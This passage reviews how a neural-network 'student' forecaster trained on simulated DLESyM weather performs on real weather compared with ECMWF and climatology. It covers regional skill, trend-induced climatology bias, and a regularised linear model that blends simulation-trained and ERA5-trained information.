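The pattern of skill carried over best from the simulated atmosphere to the real one. The table below compares the student's gains over probabilistic climatology in the two atmospheres. The figures for the simulated atmosphere come from rounded scores and could be wrong by several percentage points over the ocean.

| Region | DLESyM, simulated | Student, simulated | Student, real | ECMWF, real |
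|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical land | 5% | 2% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Extratropical land | 0% | −3% | −4.2% | −1.6% |
| Tropical ocean | 18% | 14% | 17.8% | 24.0% |
| Extratropical ocean | 6% | 4% | 0.5% | 4.6% |

The perfect-model experiment correctly indicated that most of the skill would be over the tropical ocean and that the student would do slightly worse than climatology over extratropical land. It overestimated the skill over the extratropical ocean.

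Over the tropical ocean, ECMWF's gain in real weather was larger than DLESyM's gain when forecasting its own atmosphere. One possible reason is that DLESyM's El Niño is weaker than the real one, which would leave less to predict. Climatology was also probably easier to beat in the real test. The real ocean has been warming, and an average of the previous 20 years is centred about a decade in the past, so it tends to be too cool. Even a bias of 0.1 K would matter, because climatology's score over DLESyM's tropical ocean was only 0.22 K. Scoring against a climatology adjusted for the warming trend would show how much of ECMWF's gain comes from this bias.

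The benefit of simulated training data also carried over to real weather, but it was smaller. In DLESyM's atmosphere, training on 11,000 years instead of 40 had lowered the CRPS by 14%. In real weather, adding the simulated years lowered it by about 4% over land and 3% over the ocean after bias correction, compared with training on ERA5 alone. Without the correction, the network trained only on ERA5 was 122% worse than climatology over the ocean, while the student was only 1% worse. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from preventing large systematic errors, which bias correction can also remove.

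The linear models give the clearest evidence of how much simulated weather is worth. Trained on simulations alone, the linear model scored worse than the one trained on 37 years of ERA5, despite having hundreds of times as much data. The combined model did best. Martin and colleagues fitted it to ERA5 but penalised it for moving away from the matrix learned from simulations:

minimise: average squared error on ERA5 + λ × (squared difference from the simulation-trained matrix).

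The number λ sets how heavily the model weights the simulations. An intermediate value, which used both the simulations and ERA5, worked best. The simulations also let the model use more detail. It worked best with 350 spatial patterns of temperature, compared with 50 when it had only ERA5, because ERA5's 37 years are too few to estimate the links between so many patterns.

Several of the simulated findings remain untested in real weather. Martin and colleagues tested only the four-week student there and did not compare it with DLESyM, so it is unknown whether the student would still outperform DLESyM seven days ahead. The seven-day result is the most likely to change, because it depended on the unusually large starting error in the simulated test.
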